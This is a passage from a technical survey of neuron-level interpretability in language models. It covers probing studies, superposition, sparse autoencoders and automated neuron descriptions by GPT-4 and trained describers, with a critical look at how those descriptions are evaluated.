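To look for the first two, they used single tokens as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted a collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a token appeared in each group. If the count rose at every step, or fell at every step, they treated the token as tracking the neuron's activation. On Quora, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased. Five counts in random order would meet this test in 2 of 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of the time.

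The researchers applied this test to 915 tokens that were reasonably common in all four collections. Within one collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs passed. The share fell to between 7% and 11% when a pair had to pass in two collections, to between 3% and 4% for three, and to 1.9% for all four.

Random counts would pass in all four collections only about once in 13 million tries, so the 1.9% is well above chance and some global directions almost certainly exist. The chance figure of 1.7% applies to a single collection. The tokens that most often tracked neurons included common words such as "can", "is" and "are".

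The drop from one collection to two is still steep. If the results in different collections were unrelated, about 7% of pairs (27% of 27%) would pass in both, and the observed figures are only a little higher. The direction of the change is better evidence of shared meaning. Among pairs that passed in two collections, the token moved the same way in both 80% to 98% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated results. A neuron's activation therefore carries some information that holds across kinds of text, but most of the words that track it in one collection don't track it in another.

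### Patterns in MLP neurons

A few months earlier, Geva, Schuster and colleagues had used a similar method on real MLP neurons and reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Their model, trained on Wikipedia, had 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons each. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, ran every sentence of the training text through the model, and recorded the activations after each word. Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. The students wrote down every pattern that occurred in at least three of these beginnings and labeled it "shallow", such as a repeated word, or "semantic", such as a shared topic.

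They found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons and 3.6 per neuron on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine layers, and semantic patterns were more prominent in the later layers.

The patterns counted in the average of 3.6 can overlap. For neuron 895 in layer 5, 21 of the 25 sentence beginnings ended in "press", whether the word referred to pushing a button, to journalists or to a wrestling move. The annotator also recorded a second pattern, news and the press, which covered four beginnings, three of them also ending in "press". The neuron therefore counts as having two patterns, although most of the beginnings ended in the same word. The 3.6 average also isn't comparable with BERT's 2.5, because the BERT study used shorter lists and counted patterns across four collections.

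Geva and colleagues argued that three matches out of 25 would be unlikely among random sentences, but they didn't test this, and only one person annotated each neuron. In the BERT study, a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random lists. A neuron with 21 sentences ending in the same word clearly has a stronger pattern than chance would produce, but some of the weaker patterns may not. Geva and colleagues also didn't test random directions, and because they used a single collection of text, they could not have detected a change of meaning like that of neuron 221.

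They did run one test that didn't rely on people to spot patterns. For 1,600 neurons, they removed a word from the strongest examples and measured how the activation changed. Removing the last word changed the activation less in the upper layers, as one would expect if those neurons responded more to the topic than to the final word.

Newer work on MLP neurons has added a different control, a model with random weights. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, trained classifiers to detect properties such as sentiment from activations in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers scored 0.827 with MLP neurons and 0.846 with SAE features, but the random-weight model reached 0.798. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that training gave the neurons meanings.

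### Mixed text and next-token neurons

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets. Using one dataset that mixes many kinds of text takes less work. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give such a mix as one reason why their study of MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia might avoid the illusion. They drew 10,000 prompts from The Pile, which includes books, code and academic writing, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They checked 50 of these sets of 20 prompts and found that each drew on at least two sources, with a median of four.

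This shows that the lists were varied, but not that each neuron meant the same thing in every source. Mixing sources can also hide one of a neuron's meanings. In the BERT study, the range of a neuron's ten highest activations in one collection overlapped with the range of its ten highest in another only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a top-ten list from the two collections combined would have contained examples from only one of them. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

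A neuron's reading from mixed text also depends on the proportions of the mixture. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how the MLP neurons of a small coding model respond to elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop. He generated the prompts from a written list of properties, including length and surrounding code, so that he could change the proportions afterwards. Changing the proportions typically moved the readings 2.34 times as far as drawing new prompts with the old proportions. The new prompts kept the same core examples and varied only what surrounded them, so this comparison probably understates ordinary sampling noise.

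Neo and colleagues' other reason is that they studied next-token neurons, whose output vectors closely match a single token. They expect such neurons to promote that token in any context. This is plausible because a neuron's output vector is fixed, but they did not compare these neurons across separate datasets. The neurons can still activate in different contexts. For example, their "number" neuron was active both in "peaked at number one" and before the last word of "mobile number".

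Top examples can't show that a description is too broad, and neither reply addresses this. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They made correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checked whether the score fell, as it should. Only five methods passed, and scoring by the share of top examples that fit the description failed.

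## A neuron for French text and the neurons that share out word pairs

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose concepts and searched for the neurons that detect them, whereas Bolukbasi, Geva and their colleagues started from neurons and asked people what each neuron's strongest examples had in common. In one small model, Gurnee's team found a neuron that seemed to respond to French text and almost nothing else. In early layers, they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated word pairs, so that only several neurons together could identify a pair such as "social security". These findings are early evidence both for neurons with one meaning and for superposition.

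It covered seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The neurons are MLP neurons of the older design, without a gate. Their activation function, GELU, never drops below about −0.17, so we can ignore the negative pole here. The researchers looked for more than 100 features in ten groups, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and the occupations of people named in a passage.

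### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer. A sparse probe can use only k of them, which lets researchers see how few neurons are enough to detect a feature. For a word pair, the procedure goes like this:

1. Collect and label passages. Gurnee and colleagues used up to 2,000 passages ending in "social security", up to 4,000 in which another word followed "social", and up to 4,000 in which another word came before "security".
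2. Record the activation of every neuron in one layer on the last token. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, average each neuron's activation over the passage instead.
3. Choose k neurons. The simplest way is to compare each neuron's average activation with and without the feature and keep the k neurons with the largest difference.
4. Train a classifier on those k neurons and score it on new passages.
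5. Repeat with smaller values of k, down to one, and in every layer.

The score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). It is high only if both are high. The chess neuron from earlier, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 20%, would have an F1 of 0.32.

Averaged over all models and features, using the best layer for each, eight well-chosen neurons scored 0.890 and one scored 0.832, compared with 0.755 and 0.573 for randomly chosen neurons. One well-chosen neuron was nearly as good as eight on average, but this varied widely between features. Detecting false statements with 90% accuracy, for example, took about 1,024 neurons, and probes with few neurons did poorly. The researchers had hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron but concluded that the probe was probably detecting something like surprise at an unexpected ending.

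Precision and recall are also useful separately. One neuron found in the search for verbs had high precision but low recall. On inspection, it fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, so its category was narrower than the label. High recall with low precision suggests a category broader than the label, but a polysemantic neuron would produce the same pattern.

### The French neuron

To find language neurons, Gurnee and colleagues used proceedings of the European Parliament in nine languages. They then recorded the chosen neurons' activations on every token, because an average over a passage can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. The French neuron they found in the 70-million-parameter model activated almost only on tokens in French text. They show this with histograms but don't give precision or recall for individual tokens, so it is hard to say how many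 French tokens fail to activate the neuron.

Such a neuron can help distinguish the different meanings a token has in different contexts. A similar neuron in a larger Pythia model responds to code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but this neuron activates on it only in Go code.

The researchers also set the French neuron's activation to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by an average of 8% on French passages and hardly changed on other text. That is a large effect for one neuron out of 12,288. The result is fairly convincing evidence that the model uses the neuron, since zero is probably close to the neuron's normal value in other languages, and setting it to zero therefore shouldn't disrupt the network much.

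In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. This model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smaller one, so other neurons may carry much of the same information. The loss increases in the two models may not be directly comparable, because the neurons the researchers plot from the larger model respond to a document's source, such as the US patent office, instead of its language.

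A neuron's importance can also change during training. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) tracks a neuron for German text. Early on, the model learned to predict many German three-token sequences without it. The effect of ablating the neuron then grew from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100. Part of the later effect was indirect, because neurons in later layers had come to depend on its signal.

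### Why the probe can't prove that a neuron is monosemantic

The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text. Gurnee and colleagues think the neuron is probably monosemantic despite such exceptions, but stress that this is extremely hard to prove, because someone would have to decide exactly what counts as French and then check billions of tokens for other triggers.

Their search for a neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers shows that a good score can be misleading. The best neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which outnumbered paper titles in whole papers but were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to affect the score much.

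If the French neuron also had a trigger that occurred once in a million tokens, a random sample of 100,000 tokens would miss it about 90% of the time. The researchers recommend looking at the neuron's strongest activations in collections of text that should contain little French, where such a trigger would be easier to see.

### Word pairs in the early layers

A tokenizer usually splits "social security" into two tokens, but the pair means something quite different from its parts, so a model has to combine the tokens to handle it. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such pairs, including "blood pressure", "credit card" and "prime factors".

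For each pair, they found many single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the counterexamples. But on a much wider collection of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its top examples hardly show this variety, since 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

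The researchers could still identify "social security" by combining three neurons from one layer that all fired on the pair. Each neuron also fired on other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

A toy example shows how this can work. Suppose three neurons have the following activations at the end of each pair:

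| Word pair | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| credit card | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| prime factors | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| living room | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A looks like a "prime factors" neuron, and none of the three looks like a "social security" neuron. But "social security" is the only pair that activates all three, and its activations have the highest sum. A later neuron could add the three activations, subtract 2.5 and turn negative results into zero. It would produce 0.5 for "social security" and 0 for the other four pairs.

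Sharing neurons in this way lets a small number of neurons represent many more word pairs. Ten neurons can represent ten pairs if each neuron responds to one pair, but 120 if each pair activates its own set of three. Each neuron then fires on 36 pairs. Any two sets share at most two neurons, so when one pair is present and each active neuron has an activation of 1, the activations in that pair's set add up to 3 and those in any other set add up to at most 2.

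### Why rare concepts can share neurons cheaply

This is superposition, and its drawback is interference, in which one concept produces part of the signal for another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off by training small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

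Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature has a value of 1, reading along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31, the cosine of 72°, even though the neighbour is absent. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. This lowers the real feature's reading to 0.69, which larger weights can restore to 1. But if both neighbours of an absent feature have a value of 1, its reading is 0.62. Subtracting 0.31 still leaves 0.31, so the network wrongly outputs a positive value for the absent feature.

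Such coincidences are uncommon when features are rare. If features occur independently, each on 1% of tokens, any particular two occur together on 0.01% of tokens. If each occurs on half of all tokens, they coincide on a quarter. As features become rarer, the benefit of representing them falls in proportion to their frequency, but the number of coincidences falls with the square of their frequency. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is why rare features are good candidates for sharing neurons.

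Word pairs are even better candidates, because two of them can't end on the same token. In the toy table, "blood pressure" and "living room" together would activate all three neurons exactly as "social security" does, but the two pairs can never be active together. French is a poorer candidate because it matters for nearly every token in a passage and can occur alongside almost any subject. A model may also have to build up evidence for French from many small clues, which makes the signal graded and harder to separate from interference.

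Superposition therefore predicts many neurons with unrelated triggers that seldom occur together, and a few dedicated neurons for common and important features. The number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in principle the neurons in a large network could share a very large number of features. The introductory website AISafety.info notes that it isn't clear whether real networks get close to this limit, since they also have to compute with the features. Its article adds that sharing makes networks difficult for researchers to study, because if two connected neurons each represent five features, the single weight between them governs 25 possible connections between features.

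Gurnee and colleagues found some further support in the models' weights. To recover more features from the same number of dimensions, a network needs larger weights and a larger negative offset. In their idealised two-dimensional example, the offset is -0.45 for five features and -4.24 for ten. In the Pythia models, the combination of large input weights and large negative offsets was strongest in the early layers, and they infer that the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest. This inference is fairly indirect, because the example covers storing features in a vector rather than computing them with too few neurons, and other things could produce the same weights.

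### Comparing neurons with learned features

If superposition is common, learned features should be easier to interpret than neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested this on a language model with one layer and 512 ReLU neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion examples of the layer's activations and focused on one with 4,096 features.

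One of these features responds to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. No neuron responded similarly. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

To compare neurons and features more generally, an annotator scored 162 of them without knowing which were which. The examples came from evenly spaced intervals across each one's activation range, because many polysemantic neurons seem monosemantic when only their strongest activations are examined. The score, out of 14, reflected how confident the annotator was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the examples and the tokens the neuron or feature promoted. The median neuron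 scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't suggest any explanation, while the median for the features' intervals was 12.

A test with Anthropic's model Claude supported the same conclusion. Claude wrote an explanation of each neuron or feature from its activations, and a model then used the explanation to judge whether that neuron or feature promoted particular tokens. The judgements were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

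The gap in the human scores is too large to dismiss, but the scores come from one annotator, who was also an author of the paper. The researchers had excluded the features that never or almost never activated, about 11% of the total. Evenly spaced intervals also give weak activations as much weight as strong ones, although strong ones usually affect the output more.

The size of the model may matter most, because a model with only 512 neurons is far more likely to need each neuron for several features than a model with hundreds of thousands. The same study found a feature for French, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had found a French neuron in a model with 24 times as many neurons. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Other researchers disputed that reading of the evidence in 2026.

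Neel Nanda, who had supervised the Pythia study, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and published his results alongside the paper. Only 4% of the features were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by a group of two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. The "social security" example, which adds up three neurons, may therefore be unusually simple.

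### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it is enough for the directions representing concepts to be rotated away from the individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two units and represents one concept by the activations (0.8, 0.6) and another by (0.6, −0.8). Both units respond to both concepts, even though there are enough units for each concept to have its own.

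Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons with random mixtures of neurons, the same control that had undermined the BERT results. The individual neurons detected word pairs better. This suggests that neurons are special directions in these layers, and that a model with enough neurons would tend to give each feature its own neuron.

The researchers tested 21 word pairs, while a layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, so their result doesn't show that the features outnumber the neurons, which superposition requires. They argue that the full number of useful phrases, names and facts must be far larger, since GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons. This argument is plausible, but it is based on what text contains rather than a count of the features the network represents.

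Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron directly. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common situations, each followed by a different token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, although the model never separates the two situations that share it. They also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

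Two features can also share a neuron by chance, because a network starts from random weights and both may begin on that neuron and stay there. AISafety.info cites work in which this affected a constant fraction of the neurons, depending on the ratio of concepts to neurons.

Some neurons may appear polysemantic only because a word has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemantic neurons overlook this. Geva and colleagues' "press" neuron is a likely example. But shared words can't explain a neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

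Superposition can also occur in the residual stream without polysemantic neurons. Each layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 numbers. Even if every neuron in a layer responded to exactly one feature, their output vectors would have to overlap. Some of a layer's neurons must be polysemantic only when the layer computes more features than it has neurons.

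Sparse probing results are similarly ambiguous. If one neuron detects a feature poorly and several together detect it well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features. A model could recognise living female footballers by combining three monosemantic neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for football. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons related to gender, to whether a person is alive, and to particular sports.

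### What changed with model size

Larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend differed between kinds of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with few neurons as the models grew. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and word pairs. The smallest models had the best single neurons for detecting some very simple properties of the text.

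Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two processes have opposite effects as models grow. A larger model can learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, so that one neuron is enough to detect each of those features. It can also split a broad feature into several narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Each of these neurons would be easier to describe than the original, but a probe for capital letters would need several of them, so its single-neuron score would fall.

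All seven models had the same basic design and training data, and the largest was small even for 2023. The results show that a concept can gain or lose a dedicated neuron as models grow, but they are weak evidence about which concepts have one in much larger models.

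## The neurons of GPT-2 XL as described by GPT-4

Gurnee and colleagues chose their concepts in advance, so most of the neurons in their models remained undescribed. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), they had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write the descriptions. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in all. These neurons, like those in Pythia, have no gate, so we can again ignore the negative pole.

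### Explain, simulate and score

The method repeats three steps for every neuron:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that activated the neuron most, with the activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual amount of text as five passages of 64 tokens.
2. GPT-4 then receives the description and other passages without their activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
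3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the description's score.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are (0, 0, 8, 2) and GPT-4 predicts (0, 1, 9, 0). Both lists average 2.5. The real activations differ from that average by −2.5, −2.5, 5.5 and −0.5, and the predictions by −2.5, −1.5, 6.5 and −2.5. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the results gives 47. The squared differences add up to 43 for the real activations and 57 for the predictions, so the correlation is 47 / √(43 × 57), or 0.95.

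A cruder prediction of (0, 0, 10, 0) would score slightly higher, at 0.97, even though it predicts 0 where the activation is 2. The score depends mostly on finding the peaks. It doesn't depend on scale, so predictions a tenth as large would score the same.

Scoring typically uses five passages that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that random passages alone would not work well because neurons fire so rarely that many samples would contain hardly any strong activations to predict.

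Bills and colleagues also used a test that took more compute, called ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with GPT-4's predictions while GPT-2 XL was running, measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, and compared this with the change when they used the neuron's average activation instead. If the predictions changed the probabilities by 0.01 and the average changed them by 0.04, the score would be 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 0.75. The correlation was a reasonable substitute for this score, and people also tended to prefer the descriptions with higher correlations. A perfect ablation score would show that the description predicts the activations well enough to reproduce the output, but it wouldn't show what the neuron contributes to that output.

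### Most descriptions scored poorly

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. In layer 10, for example, the average score was 0.147. The scores are correlations, so a description that scores 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variation in a neuron's activations on the scoring passages, while one that scores 0.147 accounts for about 2%. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

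Some of this was due to GPT-4's limits. Humans wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. More capable models also wrote better descriptions, which gave OpenAI reason to expect improvement as models advanced.

Scores also depended on the choice of unit. The researchers started with random directions in layer 10, then repeatedly described each direction and adjusted it to fit the description's predictions. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of individual neurons. The procedure was designed to raise this score, so a large gain isn't surprising, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions. But a lack of describable directions can't explain the neurons' low scores.

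OpenAI considered most of the well-described neurons uninteresting. People found some of the more interesting ones by hand. Steven Bills found a "pattern break" neuron, which responds when a token departs from a pattern in the preceding text. Dan Mossing found simile neurons by taking each neuron's average activation for each token and looking for cases where these averages predicted the neuron's activations badly. The averages ignore context, so "like" gets the same value whether it introduces a simile or means "enjoy". Neurons that the averages predict badly are therefore good candidates for context-sensitive ones.

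Later work found such neurons without searching a large text collection. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses a single sample text and the weights of GPT-2 Small, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL, to approximate how the model's first-layer neurons respond to the surrounding text. One of the neurons it identifies distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

### What scoring on top examples hides

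Leo Gao, another member of the OpenAI team, found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions were often too broad. The scoring passages make this mistake hard to detect. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to the word "stop". The five passages that activate the neuron most strongly all contain "don't stop", so the description correctly predicts its activations there. The description would also wrongly predict activation on "bus stop", but five random passages will rarely contain that phrase.

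*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) calculates the chance of catching such an error. Its hypothetical neuron fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description could therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time, even though one of the two years it names never activates the neuron.

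Mixing strong and random passages also makes it easy to earn part of the score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's GPT-2 XL data. The files list the five strongest passages first, and a rule that used only this order, with no description, had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, which probably inflates its result a little, but the result still shows that a low positive score is hardly evidence that a description is right.

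A score near 0.8 usually requires predicting which tokens within a passage activate the neuron. To find the highest score possible when predicting the same activation for every token in a passage, Chen used the passage's true average activation, and the scores averaged only 0.288. A description that scores near 0.8 may still fail on texts chosen to test it.

### Firing on the concept and only on the concept

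Huang and colleagues tested whether the best-described neurons fired on all inputs that fitted their descriptions and on no others. They counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 in the released data and tested a sample of 300.

To look for text that fitted a description but did not activate the neuron, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that matched the description and put each in a sentence. For "color-related words", one sentence mentioned "shades of magenta". To look for unrelated triggers, they searched a large text collection for phrases that activated the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether each fitted the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and left out wrong or ambiguous ones.

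On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the inputs they fired on fitted the descriptions. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of how the terms were used for the chess neuron earlier, because they treat the description as the predictor. The F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions were far better than arbitrary labels but wrong too often to rely on. Within this top group, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't mean fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1).

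Any activation above zero counted as firing, which may explain some of the unrelated triggers, since GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from much stronger activations. But a stricter cut-off could not raise the 64%, because more of the matching inputs would then fail to activate the neuron.

GPT-4 described one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron didn't fire on "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery", and in general the days it missed had no "on" before them. It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Its activation seems to depend on the preposition at least as much as on the day, but the description omits the preposition.

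GPT-4 described another neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic" in place of "negligible". The neuron responded about as strongly to words for large changes as to words for small ones. GPT-4 had correctly identified that the neuron responded to words about size, but had mentioned only small sizes. At least 6 of the 100 descriptions that the researchers inspected for unrelated triggers had a similar problem with opposites.

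Most of the unrelated triggers had no such connection to the description, but they often formed a coherent concept of their own. We would expect this from polysemantic neurons, and later methods such as *NeuronScope* (2026) give a neuron several descriptions.

The vague wording of many descriptions adds to the difficulty. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover mozzarella, or all Italian food, or neither. Vague descriptions are hard to refute and give little help in predicting when a neuron will fire.

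Huang and colleagues also tried combining neurons that were in the same layer and had similar descriptions. A classifier trained on one neuron had an F1 of 0.60, and one trained on sixteen had 0.73. But a classifier trained on sixteen random neurons reached 0.69, so much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more inputs, and choosing neurons by their descriptions added little.

### Carrying a concept to the output

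The second test asked whether the model uses these neurons to represent the concept when it produces an answer. Huang and colleagues used a method called an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one prompt into another:

1. Give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
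3. Check the answer. If the neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

The tests covered six groups of concepts, including numbers, verbs, places and people's names, which together accounted for about 80,000 of the descriptions. Each group had two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Neurons were chosen in three ways: at random, by how well their descriptions matched the concept, or by how much more strongly they fired on the concept than on other words in the test prompts.

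Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except that descriptions related to numbers did better. Choosing neurons by their actual activations worked much better than either. In the first layer, replacing the 20% of neurons whose activations tracked the concept most closely had 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

Huang and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are probably the wrong unit for understanding a model's behaviour. Their results are at least as strong evidence against GPT-4's descriptions, because some neurons did carry the concept, and their activations helped to identify them, but the descriptions mostly didn't. The activation method had some advantage because it selected neurons using the test prompts themselves, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

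The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer as expected, and 20% of a layer is still 1,280 neurons. But this test is demanding for one neuron because it counts only a complete change of answer. An effect the size of the French neuron's, an 8% rise in loss, could easily leave the model's top answer unchanged.

In some cases, a prediction can depend on a small group of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers kept these six and four neurons that are always active, and removed the rest of the MLP computation in those layers. The model's predictions barely changed, with a median KL divergence of 0.053 (zero means identical probabilities). This experiment tested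 the group's effect on the output, which a description of what activates the neurons could not have established.

A high score from GPT-4 therefore justifies expecting the neuron to fire on text similar to the passages used for scoring, but it isn't yet evidence of what effect the firing has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help the model keep count of sentences, and its description and score would be the same in either case.

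Researchers can describe a neuron's effect on the output in a similar way. In *ADAG* (2026), a language model receives a description of the continuations a neuron promotes and suppresses, then predicts the neuron's effect on each possible continuation on a scale from −10 to 10. This gives the neuron's effect its own score.

### A trained describer for Llama 3.1 8B

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept OpenAI's three steps but trained smaller models to write the descriptions and predict activations. Because Llama's neurons are gated, the researchers described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron activated negatively on places in the north-western United States, while its positive examples mentioned the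 east coast and the eastern Sierra.

The largest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the one with the highest score. Neuron 8883 in layer 31 shows why this helps. The passages that activated it most strongly included English legal text in capital letters, a Russian answer about datasets and an Italian sentence about black holes. One candidate description, about stability and reliability, scored 0.08. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The first may have been based on the meaning of words like "stable", when only their spelling mattered.

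Choi and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions for each pole of 2,000 neurons, then trained it to produce the best ones. The trained model wrote 25 descriptions for each pole of every neuron, and they kept the best. The whole project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

To compare the results with human work, the researchers tried out four people and chose the one whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a member of the research team. This expert described one pole of each of 100 random neurons, spending about 3.6 minutes per neuron.

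| Model that predicted activations | Average score, automatic descriptions | Average score, human descriptions | Neurons on which the automatic description scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B with instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automatic descriptions scored higher than the expert's with both predictors, but the comparison was uneven. The expert could see the scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 from the machine. The trained predictor had also learned from machine-written descriptions, so it may have favoured that style. With the second predictor, which had no such training, the difference was smaller and statistically weaker.

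A score also depends a lot on the model making the predictions. In the two rows, the same descriptions scored 0.61 with one predictor and 0.38 with another, so 0.61 doesn't mean that Llama's neurons are four times as easy to describe as GPT-2 XL's. Choi and colleagues also scored descriptions on 20 strong passages and five random ones, whereas OpenAI had used equal numbers of each.

Choi and colleagues' descriptions still apply mainly to the strongest activations. When they traced particular behaviours in Llama, the neurons responsible sometimes had activations well below the range the descriptions covered. They also found "bible" neurons active on text unrelated to the Bible. They suggest that superposition may be the cause, and that observing these misfirings could help explain some of the model's mistakes.

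### Catalogues with millions of neurons

Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, began in the summer of 2023 as a public reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI's release. It later expanded to SAE features and other units, then returned to neurons on a much larger scale. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models and had 1.3 million explanations from its community. Even if each explanation described a different neuron, only about 15% of the neurons would have one.

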